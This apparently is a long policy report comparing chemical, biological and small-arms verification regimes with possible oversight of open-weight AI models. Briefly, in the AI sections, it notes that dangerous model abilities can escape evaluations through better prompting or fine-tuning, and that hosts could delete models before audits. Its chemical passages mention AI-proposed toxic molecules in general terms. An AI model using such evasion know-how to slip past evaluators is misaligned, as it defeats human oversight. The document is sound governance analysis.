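| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

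At that rate, the average plant making unlisted chemicals would wait about 32 years between visits. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, then about 80 a year during the pandemic, and has not returned to the earlier level. Its inspectors spent 2,223 working days on these visits in 2024, less than half a day for each site open to inspection. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors spend more than six times as many days on far fewer facilities.

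For a Schedule 3 site or one making unlisted chemicals, the government gets five days' notice and the inspection lasts up to 24 hours. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They may look at the places where raw materials arrive, the pipes that feed the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, and the storage and waste areas. They could ask about any pipes or safety equipment that make no sense for the declared product.

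Companies worry that inspectors will learn how they make their products, and the rules protect them in several ways. Inspectors can see records only if the inspected government agrees that this will help, and they need its consent to send samples to an outside laboratory. At plants making unlisted chemicals, the government can manage inspectors' access, for example by covering equipment unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors can also set their analysis instruments to report only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that the company's other ingredients stay secret. Inspectors seldom take samples, however, and did so on only six of the 200 visits in 2024 and on none in 2021 or 2022.

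In 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", meaning doubts about compliance that a team can't resolve, but they found a lot of poor paperwork. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declaration. Because of errors in declarations, three teams went to plants that were not subject to inspection.

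Trade reports are less reliable. When a listed chemical crosses a border, the exporter's government and the importer's government both declare it, so the OPCW can compare their figures. For 2023, member states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals large enough to require matching reports, and in 567 of them, or 70%, the two sides disagreed. Most of these mismatches probably come from different customs codes, late shipments and clerical mistakes, but they still make the comparison much less useful because a real diversion would be hard to distinguish from an error.

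### Why nobody has called a challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover only the places a government has declared. Iraq hid its nuclear programme from the IAEA in the 1980s partly by working in places it hadn't declared, and the chemical treaty's drafters wanted a way to reach such sites. Under Article IX, any member can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

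Challenge inspections are fast and hard to block. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop one it considers frivolous or abusive, and needs the votes of three-quarters of its 41 members. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after their arrival, while they monitor vehicles leaving the site. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours, and the state may cover equipment and put away papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

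No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, as far as public records show. The OPCW received no requests in 2024, and in July 2025 its Council was still discussing how ready the staff were to carry one out, according to its agenda (OPCW, 2025). The evidence for 2026 is thinner, though a first request would have been major news. Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists 25 documents from mid-September to early November, and none of the titles mentions a challenge inspection, but the catalogue is incomplete.

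Governments' reasons for not requesting challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are probably political. A government that accuses another and finds nothing is embarrassed, and may have revealed what its spies know. The accused state can respond by requesting an inspection of its accuser. It also has about five days to clean up, so an inspection that finds nothing could make a guilty state look innocent. In 1998 the United States weakened the principle that states cannot refuse these inspections by passing a law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception.

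One easier option for a state that suffers an attack is to invite OPCW experts to its own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning and Ukraine did in 2024. The experts can identify the chemical without access to the suspect's laboratories.

The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, as supporters argue, but nobody can test this. No state has requested one in nearly three decades, so a first request would seem like an extraordinary accusation. The convention's inspectors therefore have no tested way to get into undeclared factories, although they know a great deal about declared ones.

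### Novichok and the slow list

The nerve agent used in Salisbury in March 2018 belonged to the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention the next year without listing these agents. Mirzayanov published their chemical structures in a memoir in 2008, and leaked cables show that the United States told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed.

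The poisoning ended this reluctance. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions to Schedule 1 in October 2018. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, made its own proposal. Member states adopted both in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), these were the first changes to the convention's lists since the convention came into force in 1997. They added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, not all of them Novichok agents.

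The amendment took effect 27 months after the poisoning and almost 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure. Procedure caused only part of the delay. Governments have to describe a chemical to list it, and they were reluctant to draw attention to a weapon that few people knew how to make. Using Novichok as a weapon was illegal throughout, but until 2020 laboratories didn't have to declare small amounts of it, Schedule 1 trade limits didn't apply to it, and inspectors on routine visits had no particular duty to check for it.

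### What the working group on AI reported in March 2026

AI could make the lists go out of date faster by helping people find unlisted toxic chemicals. During 2025, an OPCW working group of 15 experts studied AI's effects on the convention. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. It cites a 2022 study in which researchers reconfigured a commercial drug-discovery model to look for toxicity. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, some of them related to known weapons.

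Those results were predictions. The researchers didn't make the molecules, so a chemist would still have to find out whether each one could be made, was stable and was as poisonous as predicted. The working group notes that making such chemicals has historically required tacit knowledge, but thinks that planning software can now replace some of it. It recommends that the OPCW use similar tools to search for unlisted chemicals of concern and for ways of making known weapons from unlisted ingredients. The OPCW would then have to protect the results, which would be sensitive, like the biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues withheld.

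Automated laboratories could make factory declarations a less reliable guide to who is doing what chemical work. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment at the provider's site. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. The customer may never buy the chemicals or equipment, so authorities who watch for suspicious purchases would miss some of the activity. According to the OPCW report, automated laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research, and a RAND study it cites identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. With so few providers, customer checks and activity logs are practical for now. But some of the design software is free to download and run locally, where no provider can check the user.

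The working group also reported that about 90 states submit declarations to the OPCW, in six languages and at lengths ranging from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Because staff have to type these declarations in by hand and much of the archive exists only on paper, the OPCW lacks the searchable records it would need to notice trends and inconsistencies, such as the mismatched trade figures. The group recommends software that would read and translate declarations, with staff approving every record and the original text left unchanged. Faster processing would help staff find mistakes in what states report, but not factories that states leave out.

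The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It suggests that the organisation contribute to technical standards, keep a list of companies offering chemical design tools, and help governments recognise signs of misuse, such as repeated requests about toxic structures without a legitimate reason. Only the company hosting the tool would normally see those requests.

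### Tiers and declarations for models

A comparable system for AI models could start by sorting them into tiers. The top tier would hold models that few people have a good reason to own because they were built for hazardous work, such as one trained on weapons-related biology to test a safeguard. A middle tier could cover models with strong dangerous skills and a limited set of users, as Mythos Preview had. General models in wide commercial use, such as Kimi K3, would resemble Schedule 3 chemicals. Any other large training facility would be the equivalent of the fourth class, declared because of what it could produce.

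Sorting models is harder than sorting chemicals. Phosgene has the same properties in every factory, whereas a model's measured abilities depend on who tests it and what further training it has had. A cheap round of fine-tuning could move a model from the bottom tier to the top. A list of named models would also soon be out of date, since Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor less than four months after K3's. Tiers would have to depend on measurements that apply automatically to each new model, like the numerical tests in China's draft export catalogue.

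Governments have already tried declarations for AI. President Biden's 2023 order, which is no longer in force, required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners to report computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23 operations. Like the convention's lower tonnage for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine compounds, this set a lower threshold for material closer to a weapon. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model, open or closed, reaches 10^25 training operations, and lets the Commission evaluate such models.

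Covering developers would be much easier than covering the chemical industry. The leading open models come from a handful of companies, so auditors could visit all of them every year instead of choosing at random from thousands of factories. Developers could declare a model's tier, training compute and test results before release, so that defenders would know what was about to become available. The scheme would need China's agreement.

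Open weights also make the testing part of an audit easier. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it, so it did not need permission to enter a building or have to promise to protect trade secrets. Auditors could repeat a developer's tests on the published weights, but they would still have to visit the company to check how it trained the model and on what data. During the visit they could use managed access, as chemical inspectors do, for example by searching the training data for hazardous documents without taking any of it away.

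A clean inspection result would be weaker evidence for an AI model than for a chemical factory. Chemical samples can show whether a listed substance is present, but a model that shows no dangerous skill in a test may still show it with a better prompt or some fine-tuning. Five days' notice would also be far too long for a hosting company, because an operator can delete a model in minutes and leave nothing like a chemical residue. Auditors would need logs that the company couldn't rewrite.

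Large hosts could declare which models they run, on how many chips, and how they check their customers. In chemical trade, declarations can be cross-checked because when a country exports thiodiglycol, the importing country reports it as well. A public download of K3 would have no equivalent check, since no second party files a report and the repository may not know who downloaded it.

### What could replace tonnage

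The Chemical Weapons Convention uses tonnage thresholds to exempt people who handle small amounts and to direct inspectors towards plants big enough to supply an army. Regulators can use training compute in a similar way for developers of leading AI models. For those who host models, the nearest measure is the number of chips they use to run them or the number of tokens they process.

Neither measure works for people who modify or run a released model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes:

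6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = about 1.2 × 10^19 operations

This is roughly 800,000 times less than the EU's threshold. Running a large model also takes little equipment by the standards of these schemes. Biden's threshold for clusters was equivalent to around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while 18 can hold K3's weights. Thresholds low enough to cover such users would require declarations from more universities, small companies and hobbyists than anyone could check.

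The chemical thresholds also miss small users. In 1995 the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with a few litres of sarin. Such production is illegal under today's convention, but a sect wouldn't declare it, and the amounts of common chemicals needed for one attack fall far below the thresholds. The drafters were mainly trying to stop armies from building stockpiles, which require factories. To detect a small group, police depend more on suspicious purchases, smells, accidents and informants.

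A private person with a downloaded model leaves less for others to notice, especially if they use it for hacking, which leaves no trail of chemical purchases. They have no site to declare, and an inspector would have no reason to choose their home over millions of others with the same file. If they hack someone, the first outside evidence may come from the victim's network.

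## The Biological Weapons Convention and a ban without inspectors

Inspectors can't visit everyone who has downloaded an AI model, but governments have banned weapons without using inspectors before. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapon, and 189 states now belong to it. No international body checks whether they comply. The Soviet Union, which helped write the treaty, violated it for most of its first two decades.

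### Consultation, complaint and yearly reports

The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) describes the measures members have in place of inspections. Article IV requires each state to take the measures needed to enforce the ban at home. Article V provides for states to consult one another about suspected problems. Article VI allows a state to ask the UN Security Council to investigate a breach and requires the other members to cooperate.

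States have seldom used Articles V and VI, and never to much effect. In 1997 Cuba called a meeting under Article V to accuse the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the members couldn't agree on what had happened. Russia made the first complaint under Article VI in October 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine. In the Security Council, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, so Article VI is of little use against them.

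Since 1987, members have also exchanged yearly reports known as confidence-building measures. These cover defensive research, high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and vaccine factories. A record 113 states, about 60% of the membership, sent a report in 2024, and 108 had sent one for the following round by 12 September 2025. *BWC confidence building measures* notes that no more than half of the members took part in any year before 2021. States disagree about whether reporting is mandatory.

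The treaty's four-person support unit collects the reports but has no mandate to judge them. Its chief told delegates in August 2025 that the reports are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). He said that 35 members had never sent one, and that 65% of that year's reports were open only to other governments. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled about 60 officials who handle these reports. Only 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 29% said they never did.

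### How the Soviet programme came to light

In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which officially developed civilian drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people on what became the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this believable. Meselson was able to take a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

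By then Western governments had a better source, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme from the inside. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts dodged questions, and the experts saw far more capacity than the stated civilian work required but found no weapons. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to stop. Russia agreed to further visits, but these ended within a few years amid disputes, and it never opened its military laboratories. The US government has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

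An accident and a defector exposed the programme, rather than the treaty's own procedures, and the programme's size made both more likely. The 1991 visits are mixed evidence on whether inspection works. The visitors came away convinced, but Pasechnik had already told them where to go and what to look for.

### An expert study, a draft protocol and a refusal

In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The group examined 21 measures, including satellite images, reviews of scientific publications, and on-site sampling and interviews. It reported in 1993 that no single measure could determine whether a state was complying, though some combinations could give useful information. A special conference in 1994 accepted the report and opened negotiations on a binding protocol.

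By 2001 the chair of those talks had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, states would declare their defensive programmes and sites such as highest-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit some declared sites at random and could investigate suspected breaches.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not help catch cheats. He also said it would put defensive research and companies' confidential information at risk, and could weaken export controls. Critics replied that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits, then faulted the draft for being weak. The talks ran on consensus, so the American refusal stopped them. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, recalls in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) that several delegations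 wanted to continue without the United States.

### The working group since 2022

Verification stayed off the agenda for 21 years. In December 2022 the members created a working group to propose ways to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group covers seven topics, including verification, and it too decides by consensus.

The BWC Working Group's proposals so far are modest. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair has since revised several times, recommended training for officials who prepare the yearly reports and a platform for voluntary transparency exercises, but acknowledged that these exercises could not replace verification. The group also plans two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to organise technical assistance.

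The BWC Working Group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in side meetings, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because a state can withdraw its consent to any paragraph if the whole report fails. In the most stubborn dispute, which is over trade, some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporters want to keep that decision to themselves. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two main objectors in recent sessions, though the United States also questioned references to "legally binding" verification.

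On verification, the delegates have mostly been deciding what a further working group should discuss. In August they approved a compromise list of topics covering prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. The last scheduled session was to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process risked "imploding" without agreement.

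President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the treaty. American officials presented the idea in Geneva that December, but many aspects were unresolved, as CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reported.

### What a visit could reveal

One technical argument against inspection is that the equipment has peaceful uses and is easy to hide. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small one fits in an ordinary room. Around 1999, a US defence agency had a team build a small production plant from commercially available parts to test how visible such a site would be. The team made harmless bacteria there, and its purchases apparently alerted nobody.

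Stocks are no easier to check. Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of uranium that should be in a plant with the amount that is there, which works because uranium doesn't multiply. If a culture doubles every hour, it grows by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million, in a day, as long as the nutrients last. A state could destroy all but one vial of its stock before a visit and regrow the rest afterwards, so a clean inspection would prove very little.

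One reason companies fear sampling is that a drug maker's most valuable secret may be the microbe that produces the drug, and a competitor with a few living cells could grow its own supply. Britain and some other governments held practice visits in the 1990s and reported that managed access could protect such secrets, but American drug companies were not persuaded.

Supporters of inspection mostly accept that it can't give certainty. They argue that declarations and visits force a cheat to maintain a cover story, and that inconsistencies accumulate. Their best example is Iraq, where UN inspectors had much broader powers after the 1991 war than any treaty would give them. Iraq denied having had an offensive biological programme. The inspectors found that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and that roughly 17 tonnes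 were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. The next month, after a senior official defected, it admitted putting them in weapons.

A rough calculation suggests that both sides are right about different cheats. Suppose that inspectors visit one declared site in 20 each year, and that a visit to a weapons site has a 10% chance of exposing it. Each site then has a 0.5% chance of exposure in a year:

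- one site for 5 years: 1 − 0.995^5 = about 2.5%
- forty sites for 15 years: 1 − 0.995^600 = about 95%

The calculation uses invented inputs, treats visits as independent, and assumes that a cheating state declares its weapons sites, which a careful one would not do. But under a binding duty to declare, an undeclared laboratory would itself be a violation, and one easier to prove than its owners' intentions. Visits would therefore have been a serious problem for a program as large as Biopreparat, but would have done little to expose a single hidden room.

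### What the ban achieves anyway

No government now claims a right to have biological weapons. The Soviet Union hid its programme and lied about it, so it could not openly threaten anyone with the weapons or supply them to allies as ordinary arms. The treaty also gave the United States and Britain grounds to demand an end to the programme once they knew of it, and Yeltsin's order came while they were pressing for this. The treaty had less to do with the end of other programmes. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and inspectors were able to dismantle Iraq's programme because Iraq had been defeated in war.

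The effect on private people is easier to trace. Britain passed a law in 1974 making it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons, and the United States followed in 1990. American prosecutors won their first convictions under that law in 1995, against two members of an anti-government group in Minnesota who had ricin, a plant toxin, but had not used it.

Guthrie credits the treaty with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many people had feared. It is hard to know how large that part was, because armies also had practical reasons to avoid weapons that act slowly and may infect their own side. Russian objections over observers have recently reduced the treaty's annual meetings to formalities, and the one in December 2025 lasted a day.

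### How much is due to biology

The contrast with the chemical treaty comes partly from the technology. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, so the OPCW can set thresholds in tonnes and expect a weapons factory to be large. No similar quantity separates a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory, and a biological sample is more likely than a chemical one to reveal a trade secret.

Other differences are political. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory under any treaty, and Western governments accepted a ban without them partly because they saw little military use for biological weapons. The Cold War was over by the time diplomats finished the chemical treaty, and much of the chemical industry supported it. Nothing about germs prevents states from making the yearly reports compulsory, paying analysts to read them or letting a majority vote to start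 an investigation. But a legal right to inspect doesn't guarantee that governments will use it, and no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty.

### Published weights and private use

Open-weight AI models are easier to inspect than biological laboratories in one respect. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in mid-2026, argue that researchers anywhere can check a published model against an agreed standard without having to trust the developer or enter its buildings. They therefore see open models as a promising start for cooperation between the United States and China.

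Inspecting a model's weights mainly means testing what the model does, because nobody can yet reliably read its abilities or hidden behaviour from the numbers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the neutron detectors that let inspectors tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Experts accepted the detectors' readings as objective, but methods for examining a model's internal workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

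If Washington and Beijing each promised to stop their companies from publishing any model that exceeded an agreed score on a hacking test, either could detect a breach without inspectors by downloading the model and testing it. The two governments would have to agree on the test and on how hard testers should try to draw out the model's abilities. But they would detect a breach only after the weights were public, when the injured side could punish it but not undo it. Checking a model before release would still require access to the company.

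A promise not to adapt released models for attacks, or not to use them that way, would be much weaker. The Soviet programme needed dozens of sites, spores escaped from it, and some of its staff defected. A few people with rented chips could fine-tune a model in a day without anyone outside seeing it. An attack might be noticed later, but investigators would struggle to show which model the attacker had used.

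What such a promise is worth to a rival depends on the stakes. Let B be what a government gains if both sides keep the promise, L what it loses if it complies while the other secretly cheats, and p the chance of that cheating. Compliance pays only if:

(1 − p) × B > p × L, or p < B ÷ (B + L)

A government can accept up to a 50% chance that its rival is cheating if it would lose as much when the rival cheats as it would gain when the rival complies, but only a 10% chance if the loss would be nine times the gain. For the United States in 1972, the possible loss seemed small because it had already given up biological weapons and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Intelligence agencies value hacking tools much more than biological weapons, so they would want far better evidence that a rival was complying, and there is hardly any such evidence for private use of open weights.

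Governments could reduce the possible loss by strengthening their own defences, as they do with vaccines and disease surveillance. For AI, that would include adapting open models to attack their own networks and find weak points. To outsiders, this would look much like cheating. The biological treaty has the same difficulty. In September 2001, weeks after rejecting the protocol, the United States had to explain press reports of secret defensive projects. These included the small plant built from commercial parts, which the United States had left out of its yearly reports.

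## Marking and tracing small arms

Governments have agreed on a way to trace how a particular gun passed from lawful owners to criminals or rebels. They agreed to ban biological weapons entirely, but they have never tried to ban pistols and rifles, which armies and police forces rely on and many countries let civilians own.

There are too many guns to recall. Civilians held an estimated 857 million firearms in 2017, only 12% of them registered, according to the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva (cited in Vázquez del Mercado, Scaturro and Goodwin, *Measuring the Scope and Scale of Illicit Arms Trafficking*, 2025). A UN disarmament official put the number of all firearms in circulation at more than 1 billion (United Nations, *Briefing Security Council, UN, Civil Society Leaders Sound Alarm*, 2025).

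Guns also last a long time. By some estimates, the number of new small arms bought each year is only about 1% of those already in circulation. The United States sent El Salvador's authorities 30,000 M-16 rifles during Central America's civil wars in the late twentieth century. Many are still in circulation, and gangs have used them.

Most illicit guns were legal at first. Their move from lawful to unlawful hands is called diversion. A soldier may sell his rifle, thieves may rob an armoury, or a buyer may give the exporting government a forged certificate of who will use the weapons. In South Africa, about 30,000 police guns were reported lost or stolen between 2003 and 2023. A government that knows where diversion happens can try to stop more guns from being diverted the same way.

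### What the 2005 instrument requires

The UN General Assembly adopted the International Tracing Instrument on 8 December 2005. It covers weapons that people can carry, from revolvers to portable anti-aircraft missile launchers, but not ammunition. The text says it does not restrict states' right to make, buy or keep weapons for their own security.

Under the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace*, a gun should receive marks at several points in its life:

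- when a factory makes it: the manufacturer, the country and a serial number, or an equivalent code
- when a country imports it: that country and, where possible, the year
- when a government sells it to civilians: the country whose stocks it came from, if its existing marks don't allow tracing
- when police find it in unlawful hands: a unique mark, unless they destroy it

Governments must also mark the guns that their own forces hold. The serial number should go on a part that the gun can't work without, usually the frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism. It must be readable without tools and, as far as technically possible, experts should be able to recover it if someone removes it.

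States should keep records indefinitely if they can. The minimum is 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 years for all others, including import and export records. A company that closes must pass its records to the government. A rifle made in 2006 could easily still work after the obligation to keep its records ends.

A state that finds an illicit gun can ask another state for help tracing it. It must explain why the gun is illicit, describe its marks, type and calibre, and say how it will use the information. The other state must respond promptly, but the text sets no deadline. It may delay or refuse to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security, if it gives its reasons.

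### Following one rifle

Suppose police in Country A seize a rifle from a gang in 2026. Its marks give the manufacturer, the country of manufacture (Country B) and the serial number 48213. Another mark shows that Country C imported it in 2012.

The police photograph the rifle's marks and identify its model, because two manufacturers may have used the same serial number. Country A then sends a request to Country B, where the manufacturer's records show that the rifle was one of 500 sold to Country C's defence ministry. Because the rifle has an import mark, Country A could also have sent its request directly to Country C.

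Country C's records show that the ministry gave the rifle to a police armoury in 2014. The armoury listed it in its 2017 inventory but not in the next one, in 2019, and nobody recorded a sale, transfer or destruction. The rifle therefore probably left lawful possession at that armoury between 2017 and 2019.

The trace ends there, because the instrument defines tracing as following a weapon to the point where it became illicit. Detectives still have to find out how the rifle reached the gang, but Country C now knows which armoury to investigate and can check whether other rifles are missing. If 40 more are missing, it can enter their serial numbers in a database run by Interpol, the international police organisation, so that police elsewhere will recognise the rifles.

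In practice, the records may stop at a gun's first buyer. US law forbids a central federal register of gun owners, so federal staff trace a gun by contacting the manufacturer, then the wholesaler, then the shop that first sold it, whose records identify the first buyer. If that person later sold the gun privately, there may be no record of who bought it.

### A political promise and a treaty

According to the Small Arms Survey (2006), governments argued until the end of the negotiations over whether the tracing instrument should be legally binding. They settled on a political commitment, so a state that ignores a tracing request does not violate a treaty. An older agreement, the UN Firearms Protocol of 2001, is legally binding on the states that join it.

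| | Tracing Instrument | Firearms Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Political commitment | Treaty |
| States covered | All UN members | Only those that join, which the United States has not |
| Items covered | Small arms and light weapons | Firearms, their parts and ammunition |
| Import marks | "To the extent possible" | Required |
| Minimum time for keeping records | 30 years for manufacture, 20 for the rest | 10 years |
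| Sales between governments | Included | Exempt |

The Firearms Protocol is stronger mainly on criminal law. Its members must make it a crime to traffic in guns or illegally remove the marks on them. A shipment between two members can count as trafficking just because the guns lack the required marks, even if both governments approved it.

The protocol's exemption for sales between governments is a serious gap, because many of the guns used in wars began as military supplies. The tracing instrument also has more detailed rules on how states should help each other, which the Small Arms Survey judged to go well beyond existing standards.

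### How often tracing succeeds

The best-known success rate for tracing is an official indicator for the UN's development goals. It measures the share of seized, found or surrendered arms whose illicit origin or context the authorities have established. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues report 28%, based on data from only 14 countries. The UN's statisticians consider the method clear but the data inadequate.

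The countries that traced a high share of their seized guns had seized few, while some that seized many had traced only a small share. This makes any average hard to interpret. Suppose one country traces 80 of 100 seized guns and another traces 1,000 of 10,000. The average of their two rates is 45%, but together they traced only about 11% of the guns they seized. A change in the tracing rate is also ambiguous, because it may reflect better police work or a change in the illegal market.

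A UN disarmament official presented newer figures to a meeting on small arms in June 2026, according to the UN's automatic transcript. Tracing requests produced a match 42% of the time in 2024 and 47% in 2025, though the rate was as low as 6% in some categories. The states that reported sent five times as many requests in 2025 as in 2022 and received three times as many.

These figures probably overstate how well the system works. Only 83 states submitted a national report for 2026, down from 120 in 2018, and only 22 states supplied any data on tracing. States that trace few guns have little to report and may prefer not to publicize it. Still, 69 states now have tracing procedures, and 89% of reporting states said they mark government-owned guns, up from 81% two years earlier.

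Independent investigators have traced weapons in places where governments rarely do. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, sends teams to photograph weapons captured in wars, then asks manufacturers and exporting governments where they sent the weapons. By the end of 2017 it had documented more than 40,000 items recovered from the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, most of them ammunition. One anti-tank missile, made in the European Union and bought by the United States, passed through an armed group in Syria and reached Islamic State forces in Iraq within two months of leaving the factory.

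That investigation showed that governments had deliberately sent weapons into a war where others then captured or bought them, which marking the guns could not have prevented. Conflict Armament Research can examine only what local forces let it see, so its sample may not represent everything a group holds, and it relies on voluntary answers to its trace requests. But its work shows that a trace can succeed in a war zone if the marks are intact and the supplier cooperates.

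### Where the trail breaks

People who sell stolen guns often remove the serial number. A UN study of this practice drew on replies from 38 states and on more than 11,000 weapons from 28 countries. Of the states that replied, 90% had seized some guns with erased marks. Most people who erased marks used simple tools such as grinders and drills.

Whether a laboratory can recover a removed serial number depends partly on how the factory applied it. Stamping presses the characters into the metal and disturbs the metal underneath, so traces may survive after someone grinds the surface flat. Guidance cards from the Small Arms Survey rate stamped marks as the most likely to be recoverable. Laser engraving is faster, but the cards say that a laser mark cannot be recovered once removed. However, *Emerging Technologies Affecting Small Arms and Light Weapons Controls*, from the campaigning group International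 Action Network on Small Arms, says that polishing and a special microscope can sometimes reveal one.

A readable serial number helps investigators trace a weapon only if there is a record of who held it. In the first two days of Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine's government handed more than 25,000 automatic rifles to civilians and asked only for an identity card. This was understandable with an army advancing on the capital, but officials now estimate that the country may have up to 5 million unregistered weapons. Elsewhere, officials have to rely on paper files, which may be damp, burnt or lost. Inventories can also be unreliable because the officer who keeps them may be selling guns from the armoury.

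Some tracing requests fail because the other state doesn't answer or refuses to help, and there is no penalty for either. Governments may have reason to keep quiet, since an honest answer could reveal a secret arms shipment or theft by their own officers. The UN official reported that 54% of states either don't collect data on diversion or keep it confidential.

Old guns will remain a problem for decades. If new guns add about 1% to the total each year and nobody scraps the old ones, those made since 2005 account for only about a fifth of all guns today. Many older guns have serial numbers, but the records may be gone. Others never had a record, such as the guns that craftsmen in parts of Africa make and sell for far less than factory-made ones.

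### Guns made of plastic, swapped parts and printed pieces

The tracing instrument assumes that a gun has a metal frame with one number on it and that the other parts stay with that frame. Many manufacturers now make frames and receivers from polymer, a tough plastic. IANSA says that marks made directly on polymer aren't durable and recoverable enough to meet the instrument's standard. It suggests using a laser, punching small dots into the surface, or setting a metal plate into the plastic. According to the Small Arms Survey's cards, however, laser marks aren't recoverable and dots work poorly on polymer. The metal plate therefore seems the safest choice, provided nobody can remove it without ruining the gun.

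Modular rifles complicate tracing because a soldier can change the barrel and other parts around a central component, and on some models the calibre too. One rifle may then have parts with different serial numbers, or a different calibre from the one it had when it left the factory. If a tracing request gives the new calibre, a clerk who searches for an exact match may wrongly reply that no such gun exists. Some forensic experts see an advantage in modular rifles, because each numbered part gives investigators another lead.

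A home-made gun may be impossible to trace because people can print plastic parts from a digital file, or cut metal ones with a computer-controlled machine, without adding a serial number. An Interpol representative told the UN Security Council in 2025 that criminals were already using 3D printers to make untraceable "ghost guns". Police may still be able to trace a factory-made barrel or find the seller of the parts, but they can't trace the gun in the usual way, from its manufacturer to its last lawful owner.

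### What states agreed in June 2026

About 140 states met in New York from 1 to 5 June 2026 to review progress on small arms, according to Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026). A new technical expert group, open to all states, met during the last two days. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) says in *Open-Ended Technical Expert Group (OETEG)* (2026) that the group's task is to recommend how the rules should adapt to new ways of designing and making guns.

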